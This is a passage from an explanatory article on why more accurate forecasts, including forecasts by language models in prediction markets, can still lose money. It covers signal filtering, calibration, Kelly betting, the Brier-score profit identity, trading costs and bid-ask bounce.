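The classification version was better at every horizon when the researchers kept all forecasts. Among the strongest 10% of forecasts, the regression version was clearly better at 10 seconds, and the two were almost level at 5 and 15 seconds. How models rank by accuracy can therefore depend on the share of forecasts kept, even before anyone calculates profit.

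Some of the improvement in the table is automatic, because filtering leaves fewer cases of little change and so raises the F1 score a random guesser would get. Edward Manoharan and colleagues therefore also calculated scores for large moves alone, where random guessing scores about 0.5. At 5 seconds, the score for falls rose from 0.69 among the strongest half of forecasts to 0.88 among the strongest 1%. This is better evidence that the signal strengths were informative, but a trader could not apply the same restriction, because nobody knows in advance which moves will be large. The study did not test profitability.

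Kitron and Wengrowicz (2026), in *Short-horizon mean reversion in cryptocurrency markets*, compared profit at different levels of coverage with the cost of trading. Their model used the previous twelve 15-minute returns to forecast whether the price would rise over the next 15 minutes, and it mostly predicted that recent moves would reverse. It was right 52.3% of the time for Bitcoin without a filter. Accuracy rose above 56% on the strongest signals for Bitcoin and Ether.

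Gross profit also rose, from about 0.25 basis points per trade without a filter to about 1.3 with the strictest one (a basis point is 0.01%). But the lowest realistic cost of opening and closing a position was 5 basis points, so the average trade would still have lost about 3.7 basis points with the strictest filter, compared with about 4.75 without one.

Similarly, none of the 183 cryptocurrency pairs earned enough to cover the 5-basis-point cost at any cut-off. With a minimum signal strength of 52%, the median pair earned 0.46 basis points per trade before costs. Forecasting five minutes ahead instead of fifteen reduced this to 0.15 because the price moves were smaller, while the cost stayed the same. These figures apply to traders who pay the exchange's published fees, and firms with cheaper access might do better.

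Trading only on the strongest signals cannot make a model with no skill profitable. *A Frequency-Controlled Comparison of Tick- and Minute-Based Information Bars for Cryptocurrency Markets* (2026) tested a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on six years of data. With a minimum signal strength of 55%, the model made 34,464 trades and lost 99.9% of the money. With a minimum of 65%, it made 13,559 trades and lost 45.3%. Without fees, the loss at the 65% minimum would still have been 40.2%, so fees were not its main cause.

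The loss shrank partly because there were fewer trades, which is the study's explanation, and partly because the average trade lost less. If the average trade had been as bad as before, 13,559 trades would still have lost about 93%. But the model was still wrong more often than it was right, and the trader still lost a lot with the stricter filter. Doing the opposite of every forecast at the 65% cut-off would have earned 52.9%, which the study attributes to the asset's rising price, not to any information in the forecasts.

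### Miscalibrated probabilities

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that forecasts given a 60% probability are correct 60% of the time. The effect of miscalibration depends on the type of filter. A filter that keeps the strongest 10% of forecasts uses only their order, so it selects the same trades after any rescaling that preserves that order. A filter with a fixed cut-off, such as 60%, compares each probability with the cut-off, so rescaling can change which trades pass.

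In Singh and Rezaeimanesh's study, one way of extracting signal strength from the language models gave values of around 97% or 98%, although the models were right only about half the time. Rescaling reduced the average gap between stated and actual accuracy from about 47 percentage points to 3 or 4. It did not change the order of the forecasts, so the strongest 10% were the same trades as before. But a 60% cut-off would have let through almost every forecast before rescaling and far fewer afterwards.

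A fixed cut-off can distort a comparison between two models. Suppose both rank the same forecasts in the same order of reliability, but one gives signal strengths between 52% and 58% and the other between 62% and 80%. With a 60% cut-off, the first model never trades and the second always does. Comparing them at equal coverage, where each trades the same share of forecasts, removes this difference. The break-even formula, however, requires calibrated probabilities because it weighs the chance of a gain against its size.

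Rabanser and Papernot find that rescaling does little to improve selective accuracy because calibration cannot correct a bad ranking of the forecasts. They also find that a better filter needs a score that can reorder them.

Traders can also use calibrated probabilities to size each position instead of rejecting weak signals. Singh and Rezaeimanesh tested both approaches with nine language models in 2022 and 2023, charging 0.05% for each change in position. Their baseline sized positions by raw signal strength. Trading equal amounts on only the forecasts with an estimated chance of success above 50% raised the annual return, after a deduction for risk, by 3.9 percentage points over that baseline. Resizing the positions without dropping any raised it by 8.5 points, and doing both raised it by 9.2.

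Better information explains only part of that last gain. When Singh and Rezaeimanesh repeated the calibration with the outcomes shuffled at random, the return still rose by about 5.6 points on average. With a different method of controlling risk, the gain from calibration fell to 1.6 points and was not statistically significant.

### Choosing the cut-off on the test data

The curve often looks best where there are the fewest trades. At 10% coverage, a test of 1,000 forecasts leaves only 100 trades, and the standard error of their accuracy is about 5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 58% is weak evidence of skill.

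Choosing the best point after seeing the whole curve makes this problem worse. Suppose the forecasts are worthless, so each trade has an expected profit of zero, with a standard deviation of 1%. A researcher calculates the average profit for all 1,000 trades and for the 100 with the strongest signals, then reports whichever is higher. Even with only two options, the reported profit will average about 0.04% per trade, and trying more cut-offs will raise it further.

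One solution is to choose the cut-off on earlier data and keep it fixed for the test. Singh and Rezaeimanesh chose theirs on data from 2021 and tested them on 2022 and 2023. They tried 18 combinations of model, type of input and method of measuring signal strength. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant improvement in any of them, whether they chose the cut-offs for accuracy or for return after a deduction for risk. When they chose for return, 15 of the 18 estimates were positive, but these estimates were far from independent because the combinations used only two language models and the same news.

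Researchers can also fix a set of cut-offs in advance and publish the results for all of them, as Kitron and Wengrowicz did. Readers can then see whether profit rises steadily with signal strength or depends on a single favourable cut-off.

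## Why can a forecaster who is more accurate than the market lose money?

Signal strength compares a forecast with 50%, but in a prediction market a trader has to compare it with the price. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The event might be a rise in the S&P 500 or a candidate's election. Suppose a contract costs $0.80 and the event has a 70% chance of happening. A buyer will be right 70% of the time but lose $0.10 on average. A forecaster who correctly estimates the chance at 70% should bet against the event, even though it will probably happen.

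Without trading costs, a contract's price is its break-even probability, so a price of $0.80 can be treated as a forecast of 80%. Researchers often call a forecaster more accurate than the market if their Brier score is lower than that of the prices, treated as forecasts. Such a forecaster can lose money through fees, late entry or poor order execution. They can lose even if they can trade any amount at the quoted price, because profit also depends on how much they bet on each contract.

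### Profit as accuracy plus disagreement

Let *p* be the forecast, *q* the price, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each contract bought at *q* gains *y* − *q*. Suppose a trader buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, where a negative number means selling. The difference between the two squared errors is

(*y* − *q*)² − (*y* − *p*)² = (*p* − *q*)(2*y* − *p* − *q*)

Adding (*p* − *q*)² to both sides gives

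2(*p* − *q*)(*y* − *q*) = [(*y* − *q*)² − (*y* − *p*)²] + (*p* − *q*)²

The left side is the trader's profit. The bracket is the forecast's advantage over the price in Brier score, and the last term measures how far the forecast is from the price. The last term is never negative, so a trader who beats the prices on average Brier score and sizes every bet this way makes a profit before costs. A trader with a worse Brier score than the prices also makes a profit if the last term is larger than the deficit.

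Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of this identity, for other scoring rules and any number of outcomes, in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* In one of their examples, a contract costs $0.50, the forecast is 90% and the true probability is 60%. The forecast is further from the true probability than the price is, and its expected Brier score is worse, at 0.33 against 0.25. But the trader buys 0.8 contracts, each with an expected gain of $0.10, so the expected profit is $0.08. In the identity, this profit equals the disagreement term of 0.16 minus the Brier deficit of 0.08.

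The trader gains only because the price stays at $0.50. Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that raises the price as people buy. Suppose it raises the price steadily from $0.50 to $0.90 while the trader buys the same 0.8 contracts. The average price is then $0.70, so the trader pays $0.56 for contracts with an expected payout of $0.48. The expected loss of $0.08 equals the Brier deficit.

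Gu and colleagues prove this for any such market maker. When a trader moves its price all the way to their own forecast, the cost of moving the price cancels the disagreement term, and the expected profit equals the difference in scores. Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest prediction markets, instead match traders' orders with one another. A small order there can fill near the quoted price, so the trader keeps most of the disagreement term.

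### Why a worse forecaster can profit

Hubáček and Šír (2020) argue in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that the trader has an easier job than the bookmaker. The bookmaker has to quote a price at which others can bet on either side, while the trader only has to judge whether that price is too high or too low. The trader picks the wrong side only when the price lies between the forecast and the true probability. If all three are independent random numbers from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be in the middle. The trader therefore picks the right side two thirds of the time with forecasts that are no more accurate than the prices.

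Real forecasts and prices are not independent, because forecasters and traders use much of the same information. Rearranging the expected profit shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the forecast's error and *u* the price's error, both measured from the true probability. For a trader who buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts each time,

expected profit = 2 × [mean(*u*²) − mean(*e* × *u*)]

If both errors average zero, the forecaster profits when the correlation between them is less than the standard deviation of the market's error, *u*, divided by that of the forecaster's error, *e*. A forecaster whose errors are typically twice as large as the market's can profit if the correlation is below 0.5. A forecaster who copies the market makes nothing, because the correlation and the ratio are both 1.

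Hubáček and Šír tested the idea on 9,093 basketball games from 2006 to 2014. The bookmakers' favourites won about 69% of the games. They trained a neural network to predict winners from player statistics and rewarded it for disagreeing with the bookmakers' odds. As they increased the reward, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.9%, but the loss from equal-sized bets shrank by 92%. With the largest reward they tried, accuracy fell to 61.3% and the losses grew again.

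Equal bets lost money at every setting. When Hubáček and Šír chose bet sizes to maximise the expected Sharpe ratio, most settings produced a small profit. Even with no reward for disagreement, the same forecasts that lost money with equal bets made a slight gain. Their margins of error come from training the network ten times and testing it on the same games each time, so they do not account for luck in the game results.

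*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten language models' forecasts with the prices of 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. The models could not see the prices. The correlation between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's errors was only 0.19 to 0.41, so the models and the market often did badly on different events. These correlations can't be used in the formula above, because *TimeSeek* measured errors against the outcomes, not the true probabilities.

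Lee and colleagues also looked at cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with the price by more than 20 percentage points. When the price was between $0.40 and $0.60, Claude was on the right side 80.9% of the time. When the price was below $0.10 or above $0.90, Claude was on the right side in only 19.8% of 81 cases, and its Brier score was 72% higher than the market's. They count these as losing disagreements, which is correct for the Brier score.

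A trader might still have profited from these cases. In each one, Claude favoured the side that the market considered very unlikely, and a contract on that side cost at most about $0.10. Buying one contract in each of the 81 cases would have cost no more than $8.10 and paid $16, before trading costs. This is weak evidence of a real opportunity, because the cases include repeated forecasts of the same events and a trader may not have been able to buy at the recorded prices. But it shows how a forecaster can be wrong four times out of five, have a much worse Brier score than the market, and still make a profit.

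Gu and colleagues describe one such bet, on whether Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026. During that month, the contract's price implied a 98% chance, while the model Gemini 3 estimated 22%. A bet against the rain cost $0.05 and paid $1.

### How a better forecaster loses

On a single yes/no contract, a forecast closer than the price to the true probability always indicates the right side of the bet. Over several contracts, a forecaster can have a better average Brier score than the market and still choose the wrong side of most of them.

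Suppose ten contracts each cost $0.50. On one, the forecast and the true probability are both 90%. On the other nine, the forecast is 52% but the true probability is 45%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.236, better than the market's 0.250, because the forecaster's much better score on the first contract outweighs slightly worse scores on the other nine.

| | First contract | Other nine together | Total |
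|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit, one contract each | +$0.40 | −$0.45 | −$0.05 |
| Expected profit, 2(*p* − *q*) contracts each | +$0.32 | −$0.02 | +$0.30 |

Equal bets lose money because they stake as much on a two-point disagreement with the market as on a forty-point one. Betting in proportion to the disagreement puts most of the money on the contract where the forecaster has information the market price doesn't reflect.

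The best-known rule for sizing bets is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly proposed in 1956. It chooses the stakes that maximise the long-run growth rate of the bettor's wealth, assuming that the forecast probabilities are correct. If the prices of all the possible outcomes add up to $1, the bettor can follow it by spending a share of their wealth on each outcome equal to its forecast probability. Gu and colleagues give an example in which this loses money for a forecaster with a better Brier score than the market:

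| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Contracts bought by a Kelly bettor with $1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Contracts bought under the 2(*p* − *q*) rule | −0.32 | 0.44 | −0.12 |

The forecast and the prices are both far from the true probabilities, but the forecast is slightly closer. Its squared distances from the true probabilities sum to 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the prices. The Kelly bettor spends $1 on contracts with an expected payout of $0.72 and so loses $0.28 on average. A trader who instead buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts on each outcome has an expected profit of $0.14.

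Whether the Kelly bettor who loses money is a better forecaster than the market depends on the score used to measure accuracy. Hubáček and Šír show that, without a bookmaker's margin, a Kelly bettor's growth rate equals their advantage over the market in logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. This score heavily penalises a forecast of 4% for something that happens 80% of the time, so it ranks the forecaster in the example below the market. A forecaster who beats the market on logarithmic score has a positive growth rate under the Kelly criterion, and therefore a positive expected profit.

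### The cost of betting too much

Kelly betting can also ruin someone whose bets are profitable on average. The earlier contract costs $0.50 and has a true probability of 60%. For a single yes/no contract, the Kelly stake is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of the bettor's wealth. A forecaster who believes the chance is 90% would stake 80%, but the correct stake is 20%. The table shows what happens to $100 over ten such bets, six of which win.

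| Share of wealth staked | Expected profit per bet, as a share of wealth | Wealth after six wins and four losses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (Kelly stake for a 90% forecast) | 16% | $5 |
| 40% (half that stake) | 8% | $98 |
| 20% (Kelly stake for the true probability) | 4% | $122 |

The largest stake has the highest expected profit, but only because a few lucky runs produce enormous gains. In a typical run, the bettor loses almost everything. Many bettors reduce this risk by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, often half. In this example even half is too much, because the forecast is so overconfident.

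In *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), Victor Haghani and James White describe an experiment by the investment firm Elm Wealth that tested how well people size bets when they have valuable information. They gave 118 young adults with financial training $50 each and showed them the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with the market prices blacked out. The players could bet on the S&P 500 and 30-year US government bonds, including with borrowed money. They did this for 15 different days.

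About half the players lost money, and one in six went bust. The average player finished with $51.62. Poor forecasting explains much of this result, since players predicted the direction correctly on only 51.5% of their bets, but bet sizing made it worse. They were right about bonds 56% of the time, yet they bet less on bonds than on shares. The bankruptcies must have come from betting too much, because someone making small bets with a near-even chance of winning would be very unlikely to go bust in 15 days. Five experienced traders who played the same game all made money, gaining 130% on average. They were right on 63% of their bets and did not bet when the news was uninformative.

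### When does a better score guarantee a profit?

Gu and colleagues call the 2(*p* − *q*) rule "proper betting" for the Brier score. Other strictly proper scoring rules have their own versions. For the logarithmic score, for example, the number of contracts is log *p* − log *q* for each outcome. In every case the bet depends only on the forecast and the price, and

expected profit = score advantage + divergence − liquidity loss

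The divergence is the general form of the disagreement term. The liquidity loss is the extra cost the trader pays when their own order moves the price.

Their first theorem is that proper betting has a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster has the better expected score and the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss. For the Brier score on a yes/no contract whose price rises in proportion to the size of the order, the divergence condition means that the trader must not buy so much that the price moves beyond their forecast. When there is a gap between the buying and selling prices, the trader has to be more accurate than the price they actually pay, and shouldn't bet if their forecast falls inside the gap.

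The second theorem is that proper betting is essentially the only rule with this guarantee. Any rule that still differs from proper betting as the forecast gets close to the price loses money in some case where the forecaster has the better score, even if orders never move the price. Two rules count as the same if they differ only by multiplying all the bets by the same amount or by buying one contract on every outcome, which costs $1 and always pays $1.

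The second theorem is less restrictive than it sounds because, with only two outcomes, any rule that bets on the side the forecast favours counts as essentially the same, whatever the size of the bet. Both theorems concern only whether expected profit is positive. Another rule may earn more, and neither theorem accounts for risk.

### Tests on 94,453 forecasts

Gu and colleagues compared betting rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 language models, counting versions with different prompts as separate models. The forecasts covered Kalshi and Polymarket events in sports, politics, economics and cryptocurrencies. The researchers simulated trades at historical buying and selling prices and assumed that the trades did not affect those prices.

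Five of the 18 models had a better Brier score than the market. The table shows their returns as a percentage of the money bet, or of the starting money for full Kelly. Every column of figures after the first was calculated by taking the proper-betting returns and subtracting the differences that Gu and colleagues report.

| Model | Proper betting | Equal bets | Kelly-style proportions | One bet per event | Full Kelly |
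|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | 38.9% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 8.8% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.0% | 2.2% | 12.2% | −19.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) | 27.9% | 2.0% | 11.6% | −8.7% | −100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.7% | 4.3% | 11.0% | −13.2% | +1,247% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.9% | 5.8% | 17.6% | −32.9% | −100% |

The "one bet per event" rule bets only on the contract where the model's forecast differs most from the price. Four of the five models lost money with this rule despite beating the market on Brier score. The largest differences probably include many of the model's worst errors, and the rule skips bets on smaller differences that might have offset the losses.

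Full Kelly wiped out the bankrolls of four of the five models. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a huge return, but the margin of error is too wide for it to mean much. All five models made money in the "Kelly-style" column, where the stakes are in similar proportions but a fixed budget is divided among the bets. The losses under full Kelly seem to come mainly from repeatedly staking too much of a changing bankroll.

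Gu and colleagues conclude that proper betting is the only strategy that reliably turns accuracy into profit. Proper betting earned far more than the other strategies here, but equal bets and Kelly-style proportions also had positive returns for all five models, which weakens the evidence that it is the only reliable one.

The other 13 models had worse Brier scores than the market, but five of them still made money with proper betting. One version of GPT-5.5 lost 15.4% of the money bet to its score deficit but gained 32.2% from the disagreement term, for a return of 16.8% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 33.3%). It was the only one of the 13 with a return clearly above zero. If all 13 had true returns of zero and their results were independent, there would still be about a 28% chance of at least one result like this.

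Forecasters with the same score can earn different returns. In a further simulation, Gu and colleagues created four artificial forecasters with identical Brier scores, all better than the market's, but with different patterns of disagreement. Their returns from proper betting ranged from 37.7% to 48.8%. When all four were worse than the market by the same amount, their losses ranged from 30.4% to 76.8%.

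### A month of trading with $200

Simulations can understate the cost of real trades, so Gu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, starting with $200. The system updated its forecasts and adjusted its positions every two hours. It completed 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a return of 80.3%.

The system's win rate was only 50.9%, which would be poor for bets that gain and lose equal amounts. But a contract bought for $0.37 can gain $0.63 and lose only $0.37. The system bought 35 contracts at that price that would pay out if the US president signed no executive order during a particular week. The market price implied that an order was likely, but Gemini 3 found that the president had signed a widely reported order the day before the week began. He signed none that week, and trading in that market earned $19.23,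 about 12% of the month's profit.

A few trades accounted for much of the return, which falls from 80.3% to 24.2% when the three best and three worst are left out. The annualized Sharpe ratio was 3.35, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 0.90 to 6.12. The pilot is good evidence that the method can work with real orders and fees, but much weaker evidence of how much it would earn over a longer period or with more money. One of the researchers, Nicole Kagan, works for Kalshi's research arm, and the exchange has a commercial interest in people believing that skilled forecasters can profit there.

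### Do better Brier scores go with higher returns?

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, introduced Prophet Arena, which tests language models on live prediction-market events. For each contract, a simulated trader bets $1 on whichever side looks better value given the model's forecast and the prices. These are the results for five models on 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025:

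| Forecaster | Brier score | Average calibration error | Paid back per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market but lost almost 6 cents per dollar. Grok-4 came second on Brier score and fourth on return, while Claude Sonnet 4 had the best calibration. Many of these differences are small compared with their margins of error. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4's return is ±$0.10, so the return ranking of the top four models could easily be due to chance.

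The betting rule makes the two rankings more likely to differ. It stakes $1 each time, however close the forecast is to the price, so it buys more contracts when they cost less. It also places the same bet for any two forecasts on the same side of the price. Yang and colleagues compare a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 60% chance with one who says 100%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40, but if the contract costs $0.50, both buy it and earn the same return. If it costs $0.70, the first forecaster bets against the event and the second bets on it.

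The two rankings agreed much more closely in the main contests of the 2024 US elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) scored forecasts from other betting markets and poll-based models over the last month of the campaign, then calculated the return from buying one Kalshi contract a day on the side each forecaster favoured. Kalshi's own Brier score was 0.185 in the national race and 0.182 in the seven battleground states.

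| Forecaster | National Brier score | National return | Battleground Brier score | Battleground return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | +73% | 0.167 | +49% |
| Betfair | 0.176 | +51% | 0.191 | −36% |
| UK bookmakers | 0.179 | +33% | 0.195 | −45% |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | −85% | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | −92% | – | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | −100% | 0.213 | −50% |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | −92% | 0.230 | −83% |

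In both groups, the forecasters with better Brier scores than Kalshi made money against it and the others lost. This was almost bound to happen, because thirty days of forecasts for a race share one outcome, and Donald Trump won the national race and all seven battleground states. Forecasters who gave him a higher chance therefore had better Brier scores, and those who gave him a higher chance than Kalshi did also made money.

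The 19 Senate races are a better test because both parties won some of them. FiveThirtyEight had a slightly worse Brier score than Kalshi in these races, 0.094 against 0.090, but a trader who followed its forecasts would have earned 5 cents per dollar before fees. Crane and Strumpf, who used data supplied by Kalshi, found that trading on the forecasts was still profitable when they sized the bets in proportion to the disagreement with the price. The identity allows such a profit if forecasts and prices typically differ by more than about six percentage points, because the disagreement term is then larger than the Brier deficit of 0.004.

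## How do entry prices, costs and market efficiency limit profit?

Someone who buys prediction-market contracts at $0.85 and is right 80% of the time loses $0.05 per contract on average. Someone who buys at $0.50 and is right only 55% of the time gains $0.05. For a trader who buys one contract at a time, for or against an event, and holds it until it pays out, the result before fees is

average profit = accuracy − average price paid

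A trader can raise their accuracy without any skill by buying only favourites. If prices are fair, contracts bought at $0.85 pay out 85% of the time, but the trader makes no profit on average because the price already reflects those odds.

### Direction and execution on Polymarket

Joshua Della Vedova, a business professor at the University of San Diego, looked for this effect in 222 million completed trades on Polymarket. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, which summarises his 2026 study, reports that retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million.

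Della Vedova splits each trade into direction (whether the trader picked the winning side) and execution (how good a price they got). A trader who picks the winning side gains $0.15 after buying at $0.85, but $0.50 after buying at $0.50. Among human traders the two skills were almost unrelated, with a shared variance of less than 1%. Bots entered their positions more than eight days before the outcome on average, and casual traders about three days before. According to Quantpedia, this timing accounts for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage. The rest came from better order placement and from earning the spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will accept.

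Late buyers lose money on average only if they pay more than the contract is worth at that moment. If a contract is fairly priced at $0.50 on Monday and at $0.85 on Friday, buyers on both days break even on average, although Friday's buyers are right far more often. Buying early can also be a kind of forecasting, because someone who pays $0.50 before the price rises to $0.85 may have had information that the price did not yet reflect. Some of what Della Vedova calls execution may therefore reflect better information.

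The size of the execution component also depends on the benchmark. Let *y* be the payout of the contract, *q* the price paid and *b* an estimate of the fair price. Then

*y* − *q* = (*y* − *b*) + (*b* − *q*)

where the first bracket is direction and the second is execution. A common choice for *b* is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average over all trades with larger trades counting for more. Della Vedova finds that this benchmark creates a spurious negative correlation between the two skills and understates the persistence of execution skill fivefold. The formula shows how a false correlation can arise. Because *b* appears in both brackets with opposite signs, any error in it raises one component and lowers the other.

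Findings about bots also depend on how a bot is defined. *Prediction Versus Execution* (LeCompte, 2026) counts a wallet as a bot if it makes more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total, and identifies 73,935 bots among almost two million wallets. The second criterion may favor profitable traders, because traders who lose money often quit before their thousandth trade. Silverman, Popper and Patino report in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* that most bots lost money as well. In their own analysis for Bloomberg, which starts in 2025, high-volume accounts made $131 million, mostly through 823 accounts that each gained over $100,000.

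Della Vedova repeated the analysis on 14.1 million equity option contracts from the CBOE exchange. Direction and execution were again separate skills, but this time accuracy and profit rose together. His explanation is that a prediction-market trader has only one way to use a forecast, while an options trader also chooses an expiry date and a strike price, the price at which the option lets its holder buy or sell. Suppose a share costs $100 and an option to buy it at $105 costs $1. A trader who buys the option makes $4 if the share rises to $110 but loses $1 if it rises only to $103, despite being right about the direction. Della Vedova's theory predicted the difference between the two markets, which counts in its favour, but options also attract different traders and have different payoffs, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

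### Do patient traders win?

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, also found that winners and losers on Polymarket differ in how they execute trades. In 588 million trades, the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly used limit orders, which set a price and remain open for someone to accept, while unsuccessful traders used market orders, which trade at the best price on offer.

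Suppose a contract worth $0.50 has a bid of $0.49 and an ask of $0.51. A market order to buy costs $0.51 and needs 51% accuracy to break even, while a limit order at the bid needs only 49%. But a limit order may never fill if the price rises, and it is most likely to fill when someone with bad news wants to sell, a problem called adverse selection. This may help explain why, according to Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), the biggest losers in Akey and colleagues' data, like the biggest winners, supplied liquidity through limit orders.

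Costs also explain only some of the losses. According to a blog summary of the study *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), about one in five losing traders would have made a profit without the cost of taking liquidity. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) found that traders on Kalshi bet too heavily on "yes" in markets that mostly ended in "no". Market makers, who quote prices to both buyers and sellers, profited enough from these mistakes to cover their losses to better-informed traders. Their gains came partly from other people's bad forecasts, so execution alone does not explain who profits.

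### Prices at which nobody can trade

Some price changes are easy to predict only because of the spread. Suppose a share's value stays at €10.00, with a bid of €9.99 and an ask of €10.01. Trades take place at €10.01 when a buyer accepts the ask and at €9.99 when a seller accepts the bid. The recorded price can only move between these two values, so someone who predicts that the next price change will reverse the last one is right every time.

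A backtest that uses the recorded prices would sell at €10.01, buy back at €9.99 and report a gain of €0.02 per share. A real trader using market orders would have to sell at €9.99 and buy back at €10.01, losing €0.02 per share even though every forecast was correct.

Roll (1984), in *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread*, used this pattern, known as bid–ask bounce, to estimate the spread from prices alone. Let *s* be the spread and let *d* be +1 for a trade at the ask and −1 for a trade at the bid. Each recorded price is the true value plus *ds*/2. If the true value moves unpredictably and buyers and sellers arrive at random in equal numbers, consecutive price changes have

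covariance = −*s*²/4, so *s* = 2√(−covariance)

The negative covariance appears even in an efficient market, but it matters less when the true value moves further. With a spread of €0.02 and a typical move of €0.01 between trades, the correlation between consecutive price changes is −0.33. Over longer periods in which the true value typically moves by €0.10, it is only −0.01. The estimate is also very noisy. Harris (1990) shows in *Statistical Properties of the Roll Serial Covariance Bid/Ask Spread Estimator* that noise often makes the covariance positive in a year of daily or weekly returns, and then the formula has no real solution.

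An outdated reference price can similarly make a forecast look profitable when it is not. Suppose a share last traded at €20.00, and good news then moves the bid to €20.18 and the ask to €20.22. The next trade will almost certainly be above €20.00, but a buyer must pay €20.22 and profits only if the price rises further.

The effect on accuracy can be large. Suppose a forecaster at the market's opening predicts whether the closing price will be above the previous day's close, and simply assumes that the overnight move will decide the matter. If the overnight and daytime moves are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviations are *n* and *d*, then

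accuracy = ½ + arctan(*n*/*d*)/π

When the overnight and daytime standard deviations are equal, the forecaster is right 75% of the time without knowing anything about the rest of the day. If the overnight standard deviation were 78% of the daytime one, accuracy would be 71%. Logistic regression achieved about the same accuracy in Chen's test on the S&P 500 fund, which used the same reference price. The expected profit from buying or selling at the open would still be zero.

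A researcher can check for both problems by measuring each price move from a quote available after the forecast was ready, using the ask for purchases and the bid for sales.

### Forecasting from the order book

Many short-term forecasting studies avoid bid–ask bounce by predicting the mid-price, halfway between the bid and the ask. But a trader usually cannot buy or sell at the mid-price. Suppose the bid is $30.00, the ask is $30.01, and a model predicts that both will rise by one cent. If the prediction is right, a trader who buys at $30.01 can sell at the new bid of $30.01 and makes nothing. If both prices fall by one cent instead, the trader sells at $29.99 and loses two cents. With 90% accuracy, the trader loses an average of $0.002 per share before fees.

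Briola, Bartolucci and Aste (2024), in *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting*, examined how useful such forecasts were for 15 Nasdaq shares between 2017 and 2019. They trained DeepLOB, a neural network, to predict from the limit order book (the list of buy and sell offers waiting on an exchange) whether the mid-price would fall, stay stable or rise over the next 10, 50 or 100 updates to the book.

The network did best on six "large-tick" shares, for which the minimum price step of one cent is large compared with normal price movements. Its accuracy on these shares was above 70% without a filter and above 90% on the strongest signals. These figures include correct forecasts of "stable", which earn a trader nothing. Ten updates on these shares usually took less than a second, so only a trader with very fast equipment could have acted on the shortest forecasts.

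Briola and colleagues argue that a backtest on historical data cannot settle whether the signals are profitable, because it has to assume that orders arrive in time, always find a counterparty and do not move the price. They propose counting complete transactions instead. The trader opens a position at a predicted rise or fall, keeps it while the forecast is "stable", and reverses it when the forecast changes direction. A transaction is correct if it matches one that a trader with perfect forecasts would have made. The score is

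correct transactions / (possible transactions + executed transactions − correct transactions)

Their invented example has two sequences of 13 forecasts for the same price movements. The accuracy figures below come from counting the correct forecasts in each sequence.

| | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 31% |
| Possible transactions | 3 | 3 |
| Executed transactions | 1 | 3 |
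| Correct transactions | 0 | 3 |
| Transaction score | 0% | 100% |

Sequence A misses a whole run of rises, so the trader holds the wrong position throughout it. Sequence B is wrong on most steps but has one correct signal in every run.

The transaction score does not measure profit, though. If each step were a separate price move of one cent, both sequences would earn four cents before costs. Sequence A would earn more after costs, because its trader opens two positions and B's opens four. B follows every change of direction but is late for most of them, and the score does not penalise the delay.

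On the real data, the two kinds of score moved in opposite directions as the filter became stricter. The table averages Briola and colleagues' results for the six large-tick shares over 50 updates. It uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones.

| Minimum probability | Coverage | Matthews coefficient | Transaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.35 | 15% |
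| 50% | 91% | 0.37 | 13% |
| 70% | 47% | 0.50 | 8% |
| 90% | 13% | 0.63 | 2% |

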